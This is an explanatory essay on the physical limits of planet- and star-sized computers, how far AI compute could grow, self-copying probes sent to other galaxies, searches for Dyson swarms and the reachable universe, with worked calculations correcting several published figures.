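Sandberg sketched three giant computers in 1999 to see what would limit each. The first, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its radius is 9,000 kilometres, just under the size at which diamond would give way. Fusion reactors outside a protective shield power it. Each processor is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in the trillionth of a second the processor takes to switch.

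The wiring takes up almost all of Zeus. Each processor has about a hundred links, and only one in a hundred of these goes to a distant part of the machine, but the distant links are thousands of kilometres long. The space they need grows as the fourth power of the radius, while the ball's volume grows only as the cube. In Sandberg's design the processors form a skin 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables. The skin has room for about 5 × 10²⁸ of them. (Sandberg gives 5 × 10³⁷, which would not fit.)

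At its operating temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus can radiate only about 10 billion watts of heat from its surface, the output of roughly ten large power stations. That is enough for 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. If every processor switches a trillion times a second, only about one step in 200 million can erase a bit, so Zeus needs almost perfectly reversible computing. Sandberg lists the supply of carbon, the strength of diamond and the need to stay cold as its main limits.

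The second machine, Uranos, is a swarm of computers and collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It turns 30 percent of sunlight into useful power and runs at 395 kelvin. With an arithmetic error in Sandberg's power figure corrected, it could erase about 3 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second, about 10¹⁴ times as many as Zeus. Its limits are the Sun's output and the matter in the solar system. Sandberg suggests keeping cold machines like Zeus in orbit farther out as memory banks, while the swarm does the work that produces heat.

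Chronos, the third, would collapse into a black hole. Sandberg packs 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, about 250,000 Suns, into a ball of nuclear matter 100 kilometres in radius and relies on its spin to prevent collapse. But that much mass becomes a black hole at a radius of 740,000 kilometres. Even if the ball's surface moved at nearly the speed of light, its spin would be thousands of times too small to prevent this.

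### Size against speed

Sandberg measures a machine's internal delay by the number of its processing steps that pass while a signal crosses it. The number is about one in a human brain, because nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second and neurons take about a millisecond to respond. It was 0.01 or less on a microchip in 1999. In Zeus, a message between two average processors takes about 40 billion steps.

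Even with slower switching, a processor would complete many cycles while a signal crossed the machine. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a machine of the Earth's diameter, and a processor running at 1 gigahertz (a billion cycles a second) completes 42 million cycles in that time. Light takes about 17 minutes, or a trillion cycles, to cross a swarm with a radius of 1 astronomical unit (AU), the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. For a mind thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, the first delay would feel like seven minutes and the second like nearly four months.

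A human mind acts as a whole within a few tenths of a second. Sandberg therefore estimates that a similar mind running at human speed could be about 30,000 kilometres wide before light delay began to slow it. At 10,000 times human speed, the same reasoning gives a maximum width of 3 kilometres. A larger mind must either slow down or let its parts act without waiting for one another.

The brain already works partly in the second way. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. People hardly notice, because they experience those quick reactions as their own decisions. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels and still feel like one mind at the top. This is possible, but in a star-sized machine the top level could exchange a question and answer with every part only about 16,000 times a year. Each part would do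 an enormous amount of thinking between exchanges, using memories the others had not yet seen, so in practice the machine would resemble a group of fast minds that consult each other slowly.

How much communication delays slow a machine this large depends on the problem. Testing a trillion candidate drugs splits into a trillion separate jobs, which can run anywhere in the machine. Simulating an atmosphere also works well, since each patch of air needs data only from neighbouring patches at each step. A long calculation in which every step needs the previous result gains nothing from size, because one small processor does it as fast as the whole machine. The worst case is a task in which every step needs new information from the whole machine, such as working out a plan in which the best choice for each part depends on the choices for all the others.

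Some problems would be too hard even for a machine without delays. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that no algorithm can beat the proven minimum number of steps for a task, though computer scientists know that minimum for only a few tasks. If the work doubles with each variable added to a puzzle, going from a planet's 8 × 10³⁷ erasures a second to a star's 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ would let the machine handle about 30 more variables in the same time.

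### Cold against size

The Landauer limit rewards cold machines. *Dyson Spheres* puts a typical star-powered computer at about 1 percent of the erasures it could make if it ran as cold as space allows. But a cold surface radiates very little, so it has to be huge. A sphere that sheds a star's whole output $L$ at temperature $T$ has the radius

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{L}{4\pi\sigma T^4}},$$

which grows a hundredfold when the temperature falls tenfold. For the Sun this gives:

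| Temperature | Radius | Time for light to cross | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 K (Mercury's distance) | 0.39 AU | 6.5 minutes | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 2 days | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 6 K (Sandberg's optimum) | 4,500 AU | 52 days | under 7 × 10⁴⁸ |

Going from 300 to 30 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures but requires 10,000 times the area. Sandberg puts all the solid material available in the solar system outside the Sun at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. Spread over the 300-kelvin sphere, that is 200 kilograms per square metre. Over the 30-kelvin sphere it is 20 grams per square metre, a quarter of the weight of office paper, and this has to include both the processors and the radiator. Sandberg calls the 6-kelvin version far too large to be practical. A passively cooled machine cannot get much colder until the universe cools, because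 the sky is at about 3 kelvin.

Wright favors small, hot machines over the giant, cold ones that others expect. The computing rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass raises the rate by about 19 percent. A builder with little material does best by placing it as near the star as it can survive, where the light is strongest. Such a machine also has the shortest signal delays, which is a second reason to keep it small and hot if the builder wants it to think as one mind.

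One popular design tries to have it both ways. In a Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, each shell of computers runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes an inner swarm at 300 kelvin feeding an outer one at perhaps 100. Wright shows that this gains nothing at the Landauer limit. If the star's surface is at $T_*$ and the shells are at $T_1$ and $T_2$, their computing rates are proportional to

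$$\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_*}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_1}\right) = \frac{1}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_*}.$$

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell could do all the work alone. If the engines are less than ideal, adding the inner shell lowers the total. Nesting might still help computers that work far above the Landauer limit, because the energy they use per step need not depend on temperature. Wright calculates that five ideal shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could do internal work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output by using the same energy repeatedly.

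### What reversible computing could change

These erasure rates assume a computer that erases information as it computes. Sandberg cites a proof that a reversible computer can carry out any calculation with only a modest increase in time and memory. If such a computer erased nothing until the end, the star's power would no longer determine how many steps it could perform.

A machine that gives off no heat is close to impossible. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) discusses an idealised computer made of frictionless billiard balls, which would run forever on its initial push. The physicist Charles Bennett calculated that the faint, changing gravity of gas in nearby stars would knock the balls off course within a few hundred collisions. Correcting their paths would mean erasing information, which gives off heat.

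A more realistic reversible computer gives off less heat per step the more slowly it runs. Suppose identical parts fill a volume $V$, each running at a rate $f$, and the heat per step is proportional to $f$. Each part produces heat in proportion to $f^2$. The total, $Vf^2$, cannot exceed what the surface area $A$ can shed, so $f$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{A/V}$ and the whole machine's rate $Vf$ to $\sqrt{AV}$. Earley proves that no design can scale better than this at ordinary temperatures. An irreversible computer's rate grows only in proportion to $A$. Making a spherical computer ten times wider therefore multiplies its computing rate by 100 if it is irreversible and by 316 if it is reversible.

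Gravity reduces the advantage of reversible computers over irreversible ones at astronomical sizes. Builders have to make the machines as shells to prevent collapse, and clocks in strong gravity run slow as seen from outside. The reversible machine's rate then grows only as $R^{3/2}$ and eventually as $R$, the same scaling as for an irreversible machine. Earley finds that the two rates become equal only at about the size of the visible universe.

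Keeping errors rare is easier than it sounds. Heat can flip a bit by pushing it over an energy barrier, and Sandberg notes that the chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Correcting an error takes the same energy however high the barrier is. At 4 kelvin, heat would cause almost no errors, and most of those that remained would come from cosmic rays and faults. But a machine that runs slower to produce less heat also thinks more slowly. Its internal delays would then seem shorter, so a very large mind could be more unified if it gave up some speed.

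### How far AI is from these limits

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought estimated in 2025 how much AI could improve before reaching physical limits. They measured this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹³ | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | 200 with present methods, about 10⁶ near the Landauer limit | Operations per joule |
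| Chip production on Earth | about 10⁵ | Larger share of electricity, more solar power |
| Chip production in space | a further 10⁹ | The Sun's whole output |

Together these give a factor of about 10²⁴ with energy collected on Earth and 10³³ with all of the Sun's.

At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer loses about 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This limits chips to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for those of 2025. Reversible computing could raise the limit. For production on Earth, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI chips could use 100 times their present share of electricity and that solar power could increase the electricity supply 3,000-fold.

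The software estimate is the largest and the weakest. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10²⁹. This suggests that software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching people. They add another factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹² because people study little, often from poor material, and because evolution is unlikely to have produced the best way to learn. Together, these put the total gain from software anywhere from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷. The range for the second factor came from work Davidson had not yet published, and nobody has counted a brain's operations directly.

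Davidson and colleagues call their essay a rough research note and think diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress well before physical limits do. They also leave out the speed of light. The last factor of 10⁹ comes from chips spread around the Sun, where a signal can take many minutes to cross from one side to the other. Those chips could run an enormous number of minds at once, but they wouldn't make any individual mind think faster.

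## Sending self-copying probes to other galaxies

A Dyson swarm could power the launch of a probe towards every galaxy still within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization able to settle other stars could also settle other galaxies, because the main difference is that the trip takes longer. Earlier writers had mostly imagined settlers spreading from star to star, with each colony gathering resources for the next short jump. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose launching probes from the solar system directly to each galaxy. On arrival, a probe would copy itself, build a swarm around a local star and launch a second wave at the galaxy's other stars. Two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star in range.

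### What the probe has to carry

The payload is a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg base their upper limit on its size on a design Robert Freitas published in 1980, a 500-tonne fusion-powered machine that would need 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. At the other extreme is a molecular assembler weighing 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, which nobody knows how to build. Living replicators fall in between, with the smallest acorn weighing about a gram.

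Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a replicator mass of 30 grams, including the artificial intelligence and the manipulator arms. Memory would take up little of this. DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so less than three grams could hold all the data that people had stored by about 2010. The rest of the estimate is much weaker, because the machine must eventually build mines, chip factories and launchers, while an acorn grows into only one kind of tree. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore repeat their calculations for the 500-tonne replicator, which is 17 million times heavier.

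### Launching without rockets

A rocket has to accelerate its own fuel, so Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probes from a fixed launcher instead, such as a coilgun, which pushes a projectile along a track with magnetic fields.

Armstrong and Sandberg do not work out how long the track would be. A craft under steady acceleration $a$ needs a track of length $(\gamma-1)c^2/a$ to reach its launch speed. At 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, this is 14 million kilometres for half the speed of light, and 3.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun for 99 percent. They mention lasers and particle beams as alternatives that would push the craft from a distance, without a long track.

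### Braking at the far end

No launcher waits in the target galaxy to catch the probe, so it has to carry its own brakes. Suppose a rocket turns a fraction $\eta$ of its fuel's mass into energy and puts all of that energy into the exhaust. Conservation of energy then sets the exhaust speed at

$$u = c\sqrt{2\eta - \eta^2}.$$

Each puff of exhaust changes the rocket's speed slightly. Near light speed these changes do not simply add up, but the quantity $\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)$ does. Summing over all the puffs gives the relativistic rocket equation,

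$$\operatorname{artanh}\frac{\Delta v}{c} = \frac{u}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed to be lost, $m_0$ the mass before braking and $m_1$ the mass afterwards.

Splitting uranium-235 releases about 0.092 percent of its mass as energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine achieves 90 percent of this and that fuel makes up 95 percent of the rocket, which feeds its own used-up machinery into the exhaust as it goes. That makes $\eta$ 0.000787 and the exhaust speed 0.0397$c$. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe needs

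$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.5493}{0.0397}\right) \approx 1.0\times10^{6}.$$

Stopping a 30-gram replicator therefore takes a probe of about 31 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35.

The probe's starting mass depends exponentially on its exhaust speed, so small changes in that speed have large effects. If the engine achieved only 50 percent of the ideal, which Armstrong and Sandberg say current reactor designs could exceed, the probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes. Stopping from 99 percent of light speed by fission would take more mass than Jupiter has. The fixed launcher reduces the starting mass because the probe needs to carry fuel only for stopping. A fission rocket that had to reach half light speed and then stop would start at 32 million tonnes.

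Better fuels allow faster flights. Fusion gives an exhaust speed of 0.084$c$, which lets a 15-tonne probe stop from 80 percent of light speed. Matter and antimatter destroy each other completely, and at the efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, an antimatter engine would have an exhaust speed of 0.567$c$. A five-kilogram probe could then stop from 99 percent of light speed. For the most distant galaxies, they also consider a one-kilogram probe with no braking rocket. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies around it, so a probe on a long enough flight could arrive almost at rest.

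The small fission probe would also become too light to sustain a chain reaction before it finished braking, a problem the paper does not discuss. The minimum for a bare ball of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, and by the rocket equation, more than half of the braking happens after the entire probe weighs less than that. Reflectors and materials that slow neutrons can reduce the minimum to about a kilogram, but a quarter of the braking would still remain when the probe reached that mass. The builders would have to find another way to finish stopping or send a heavier payload.

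### The energy bill

Faster probes can reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carries those galaxies out of range. For each launch speed, Armstrong and Sandberg count the bright galaxies within range and assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. They then divide the total launch energy by the power the Dyson swarm can deliver to find how long the launches would take.

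| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 0.5$c$ | 0.8$c$ | 0.99$c$ | 0.99$c$ |
| Mass of one probe | 35 t | 15 t | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Range in billions of light-years (comoving) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies in range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.52 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
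| Total energy | 1.13 × 10²⁹ J | 1.37 × 10³⁰ J | 5.27 × 10²⁹ J | 9.05 × 10²⁸ J |
| Swarm time, 30 g replicator | 1,780 s | 21,600 s | 8,310 s | 1,430 s |
| Swarm time, 500 t replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The paper's title comes from the fusion case, in which each probe has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules. After collection losses, one third of the Sun's output remains, and half of that becomes kinetic energy, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. At that power, supplying the energy for the whole fleet takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. This is not a realistic launch schedule, because it would require launching 70,000 probes every second.

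The kinetic energy of the one-kilogram probe is misprinted in the preprint and should be about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. The preprint also gives the greatest range as 4.09 megaparsecs instead of 4.09 gigaparsecs, but this error does not affect these totals.

Besides energy, the heavy replicators need fuel for braking. Braking all the 500-tonne replicators by fission would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Even if all the solid material in the solar system were as rich in uranium as they assume Mercury is, it would supply only about one seventy-fifth of the amount needed. The table's figure of 938 years is therefore for a fleet that nobody could fuel. Fusion avoids the shortage, since Jupiter holds far more deuterium and helium-3 than the probes would need.

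### Dust between the galaxies

At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain a hundredth of a millimetre across hits with about 800,000 joules, the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any impact stronger than this destroys an unshielded probe, and that the probe can repair the damage from weaker ones. They estimate the density of dangerous grains in intergalactic space at $\rho$ = 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ per cubic centimetre, or one in a cube about 15,000 kilometres on a side.

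A probe with a front face of area $A$ flying a distance $d$ can expect $dA\rho$ fatal hits, so its chance of meeting none is $e^{-dA\rho}$. For one probe to arrive on average, the builders must send

$$R = \exp(dA\rho).$$

For a probe with a face of one square centimetre on the longest flight in the plan, the expected number of hits is 3.4, and Armstrong and Sandberg get $R$ = 30.7. They must have measured $d$ in gigaparsecs, because $R$ would barely exceed 1 with $d$ in megaparsecs. They round up to 40 probes to guarantee an arrival, but at those odds the chance that at least one of the 40 arrives is only 73 percent.

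$R$ is very sensitive to the amount of dust and the area of the probe's face. Doubling the dust squares $R$, raising it from 31 to over 900. With ten times the dust, reaching each of the farthest galaxies takes about 10¹⁵ probes. With the original amount of dust but a face of 100 square centimetres, about the size of a saucer, it takes about 10¹⁴⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

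Armstrong and Sandberg apply today's dust density to the entire flight, but dust thins out as space expands, so a probe meets less of it later in the journey. Correcting for this with their cosmological figures lowers the expected number of hits on the longest flight from 3.4 to about 1.2, if galaxies do not replenish the dust. $R$ is then between 3 and 4, and doubling the dust raises it only to about 12. The saucer-sized probe would still need more than 10⁵⁰ copies.

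At this speed, the probe therefore needs the one-square-centimetre face. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it could pack itself tightly for the flight and unfold to brake. With that face, five kilograms at the density of water would form a rod 50 metres long, which seems possible, but 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod 18 kilometres long.

The uranium probe is also the slow one, travelling at half the speed of light. At that speed, a dust grain must be about 40 times heavier to do the same damage, and heavier grains are rarer. If the dust is not assumed to thin out, a fission probe with a saucer-sized face would be about 180 metres long, and each galaxy would need about 150 copies instead of two. The energy needed would rise from half an hour of the swarm's output to a day and a half. A builder can therefore solve most of the dust problem by flying more slowly and giving up the farthest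 galaxies.

### Shields, gas and the dust inside galaxies

Later work on fast spacecraft has concentrated on much shorter trips. Breakthrough Starshot is a project to send gram-scale craft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at a fifth of the speed of light. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated how gas and dust would damage such a craft. Heavy atoms in the gas, such as iron, would melt tracks a few nanometres wide and could damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres, though graphite would suffer much less. Dust would blast craters and could wear away about half a millimetre. A few millimetres of the right material should therefore protect a Starshot craft.

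Dust also makes it dangerous to leave the Milky Way at high speed. If interstellar space has the usual one part of dust to a hundred parts of gas by mass, the four light-years to Alpha Centauri contain between a twenty-fifth and a quarter as much dust as Armstrong and Sandberg expect over 13 billion light-years between galaxies. Most of these grains are too small to destroy a probe in one hit, but a probe leaving the galaxy has to cross many hundreds of light-years of them. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun may not work, and propose staging points a few kiloparsecs, or roughly 10,000 light-years, outside the galaxy. At a tenth of light speed, a first leg of 10,000 light-years would take 100,000 years, a tiny fraction of a journey lasting billions. The probe faces the same problem on arrival, when it has to unfold to brake.

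*Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) notes that nobody has tested the impact of a dust grain near the speed of light, because no machine can accelerate one that fast. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) adds that no theory of such collisions exists. Both recommend a thick solid bulge in front of the craft, or perhaps a layer of ice that keeps regrowing on a mesh of refrigerated tubes. According to the 2018 paper, magnets should deflect the gas once a thin screen has stripped the electrons from its atoms, but they probably would not stop dust. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly suggest flying a light, disposable shield ahead of the probe to ionize whatever it meets. A shield could greatly relax the limit on the probe's width, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

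### Fuel and machinery that must last

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if builders can make a probe's contents inert for the trip to another star, they can probably do so for the trip to another galaxy. This may be true of a block of diamond, but it is not true of two of their three fuels. Their fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and half of the remaining tritium decays into helium-3 every 12 years. Helium-3 also fuses with deuterium and releases about as much energy, but only at much higher temperatures, so the engine would have to be designed for it from the start.

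Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years. About 99 percent of the galaxies on the half-light-speed list are more than two billion years' flight away, and over four fifths of the uranium-235 would decay on the way, even allowing for time dilation. The published probe could therefore not brake on arrival, though a redesigned one might if it carried thorium, which decays twenty times more slowly and can be converted in a reactor into a uranium isotope that fissions. Antimatter does not decay, but the probe would have to keep it from ever touching ordinary matter during billions of years of flight.

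Launching more copies helps against dust impacts and other accidents that strike probes independently, because some probes will escape them, but it doesn't help against these failures, which come from a flaw that every copy shares. Testing for such a flaw is no use to the builders if the test takes a billion years.

A magnetic sail could remove the need for most of the fuel by spreading a large magnetic field that slows the probe as it pushes against the target galaxy's own field. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention swinging past massive objects and scooping up gas to burn. They leave all of these methods out of their calculations to be conservative, noting that a probe's low mass makes such braking easier but its extreme speed makes it harder. A working sail would greatly reduce the resources the plan needs, because nearly all the mass of the fission and fusion probes is there to stop them.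 The sail would still have to open and run properly after the long flight.

### Stopping along the way

Short hops reduce the risk from dust, because each colony can rebuild the fleet before the next hop. They would also shorten the time that fuel and machinery have to last. The saucer-sized probe that could never cross 13 billion light-years could cross 130 million with about 31 copies, even on the uncorrected formula, so a hundred such hops would cover the whole distance. Armstrong and Sandberg say that getting beyond the Local Group would become problematic if large dust grains were ten times more common, but by their own formula, 31 probes would still be enough for a flight of 1.3 billion light-years.

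Stopping to build new craft would add little time. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, notes that travel between galaxies takes so much longer than building new craft that the frontier moves at nearly the speed of the craft themselves. The greater drawback is that stops add generations of copying. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the colonies to stay close to the founders' intentions with only two or three rounds of copying. They contrast this with Robin Hanson's argument that colonists who spread by many short jumps would evolve towards rapid expansion, without concern for saving resources for later.

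The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* suggests that a probe should instead gather material and copy itself in flight, so that a whole fleet arrives at the target galaxy at once. The fleet could then settle most of the galaxy before an inert probe launched 10,000 years earlier had finished sending out its second wave. A commenter objected that the probe would have to bring everything it collected up to its own speed. This is a strong objection because, even if the probe could convert matter perfectly into light and fire the light backwards, conservation of energy and momentum would limit it to keeping at most 7 percent of the mass it picked up at 0.99$c$. The post's author accepts that most of the material would be wasted as exhaust and fears that competing colonists would burn much of the universe this way.

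Going faster similarly gains little for the extra energy. Going from 0.99$c$ to 0.999$c$ takes three and a half times the energy and saves about nine million years on a flight of a billion light-years. This would hardly be worthwhile for a single civilization, but rivals might use the extra energy to arrive first.

### Who could have reached us by now

If people could do all this, so could anyone else, and some of them would have had a head start. The Fermi question, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, asks why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when the universe has had so much time and so many planets on which to produce them. Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper mainly to sharpen it. Running their calculation backwards, they count the galaxies from which probes could already have arrived:

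| Departure | At 0.5$c$ | At 0.8$c$ | At 0.99$c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

Other civilizations could plausibly have launched probes long ago. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that might have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

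Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a lack of desire to travel could explain why we see no aliens only if it held for every faction of every civilization. A few enthusiasts, or a group fleeing persecution, would be enough to start an expansion, and a government might send out probes first just to stop them. Expansion could also be discreet, since a visitor needs only one swarm, or a few small collectors, to launch probes at every star in a galaxy. The absence of visible engineering is therefore stronger evidence against conspicuous expansion than against expansion in general.

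### What the searches have found

A swarm has to give off the energy it absorbs, mostly as infrared light, so astronomers look for stars and galaxies that are too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Warm dust looks much the same, so false alarms are common.

In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University, picked out seven candidates from about five million stars, and later added three more. All ten are small red stars with unexplained infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars were ordinary and showed no convincing signs of the youth that usually goes with thick dust. The James Webb Space Telescope took sharper pictures of two of them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that in both cases the infrared light comes from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star.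 A swarm would have been far too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two.

The 2024 team had estimated that a suitable galaxy would rarely lie behind a star. They multiplied the chance of this for any given star, about 1 in 80,000, by the 200,000 stars that an earlier infrared telescope had detected at the relevant wavelengths, and got two or three cases. But a hidden galaxy might be the reason the telescope detected a star at those wavelengths. For all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that number unrealistic too, because other checks would have removed many of those cases, but they think faint dusty galaxies could explain all the original candidates.

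The evidence on the other eight candidates varies. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) found clear contamination in two of them. Earlier radio observations had traced the infrared light of a third candidate to an active galaxy. Four more show weaker signs of contamination. Only candidate I shows none, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the same archival checks had found nothing wrong with one of the stars that the Webb telescope later ruled out.

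Searches of whole galaxies have also found no alien civilizations. In a survey of about 100,000 extended infrared sources, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) found no resolved galaxy in which aliens could be reprocessing more than 85 percent of the starlight. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, compared galaxies' infrared and radio emission, which normally rise and fall together but should not if the infrared is waste heat from a civilization. Two little-studied galaxies remained unexplained, so they kept them as possible hosts.

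*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) is the most sensitive search of individual galaxies so far for swarms of structures that capture starlight. It models each galaxy's light from ultraviolet to infrared, including its stars, dust and central black hole. When Curtis and colleagues added simulated swarms to real galaxy data, their method could detect swarms capturing 4 or 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars. None of the 129 real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

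A limit of 2.6 percent is still consistent with a great many civilizations. On Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, a single expanding civilization among millions of galaxies could have reached the Milky Way, so the absence of collectors around the Sun is stronger evidence against such civilizations than these surveys are. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, suggests that the negative results point to galaxy-scale civilizations that concentrate instead of spreading out. The results are equally consistent with there being no galaxy-scale civilizations.

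### What silence is evidence of

People would see an empty sky if intergalactic travel were impossible, but also if it were easy and nobody else existed. How much the empty sky should lower confidence in the plan depends on how likely one thought aliens were beforehand. Suppose someone thinks travel has a 50 percent chance of being feasible and is sure that any aliens able to travel would have made themselves obvious. If they were 90 percent confident that aliens existed, seeing none should lower their estimate of feasibility to 9 percent. If they were only 10 percent confident, it should fall only to 47 percent.

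Nobody has good grounds for choosing between those starting points. Olson notes that estimates of how often civilizations arise multiply together many rough guesses, so the uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude. He tries to narrow it with the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, which favours theories on which observers like us are more likely to exist. The rule favours a universe with many civilizations, but not so many that one of them would already have taken over our galaxy. If all of them expand at speed $v$, the chance that at least one is visible from the Earth comes out as

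$$1 - \frac{v^3}{c^3}.$$

In the formula, a visible civilization is one that started close enough for its light to have arrived but too far away for its craft to have done so. The range of distances that meets both conditions shrinks as $v$ approaches $c$. The chance of seeing a civilization is 87.5 percent if it expands at half the speed of light but only 3 percent at 99 percent. A deep survey of the whole sky that found no civilizations would therefore be strong evidence against slow expansion but almost no evidence against very fast expansion.

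No such survey exists yet, and Olson considers the self-indication assumption the weakest part of his own argument. He acknowledges that his conclusion could also be avoided if intergalactic travel were impossible, though he does not find this possibility compelling. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that a technological ceiling could explain the silence only if it stopped every species that ever tried, including those with a billion years more practice. The known laws of physics impose no such ceiling. If there is one, it most likely involves surviving dust impacts at high speed or restarting machines after a billion years, the parts of the plan with the least evidence behind them.

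## How much of the universe can still be reached

The expansion of space would keep most of the visible universe out of reach even if every probe worked perfectly. The largest project anyone could attempt is to settle every galaxy that a ship leaving the Milky Way can still reach. The outer limit is the edge of what Ord calls the affectable universe, the region that a signal sent from here today could eventually reach. Its size depends on how space will expand, which astronomers have debated since 2024.

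### Where the edge comes from

In a short time $dt$, light covers a comoving distance of $c\,dt/a$, where $a$ is the scale factor. Adding up these steps from today into the endless future gives the radius of the affectable universe:

$$r = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{c\,dt}{a(t)} = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_1^{\infty}\frac{da}{a^2\sqrt{\Omega_r a^{-4}+\Omega_m a^{-3}+\Omega_\Lambda}}.$$

The second form replaces time with the scale factor, using the expansion rate $H = (da/dt)/a$. When $a$ is large, only the dark energy term $\Omega_\Lambda$ matters under the square root, so the steps shrink as $1/a^2$ and their sum is finite. In a universe with only matter, the steps would shrink as $1/\sqrt{a}$, so their sum would grow without limit and light could eventually reach any galaxy.

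Ord takes the universe to be 30.8 percent matter and 69.2 percent dark energy, with $c/H_0$ equal to 14.4 billion light-years. These values give an integral of about 1.146 and a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. Light leaving today will cover nearly half of that distance in the next 11 billion years, while space doubles in size, and will take all of the time after that to cover the rest.

The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, and the affectable universe fills only 4.5 percent of its volume. A galaxy is already too far away to reach if its light arrives stretched to more than 2.8 times its original wavelength, which is true of most galaxies in the deepest Hubble Space Telescope images.

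About 20 billion galaxies remain within the limit, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is several times as many galaxies as Armstrong and Sandberg aimed their fastest probes at, mainly because they counted only bright ones. Settlers might not be able to use most of the matter even if they reached it. Ord notes that 98 percent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies.

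### Galaxies that recede faster than light

About a third of the affectable universe lies outside the Hubble volume, a sphere 14.4 billion light-years in radius. Many accounts wrongly treat this sphere as the limit of what we can reach, because galaxies outside it recede from us faster than light. Ord notes that even some astronomers make this mistake.

Relativity prevents anything from overtaking light locally, but it doesn't limit how fast the space between two distant galaxies can grow. Suppose someone aims a beam of light at a galaxy 15 billion light-years away. At first, the gap between the light and the galaxy widens at about 4 percent of the speed of light. But the expansion rate $H$ is still falling, so $c/H$, the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, is growing at nearly half the speed of light. After about a billion and a half years, $c/H$ exceeds the gap, and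 the gap starts to shrink.

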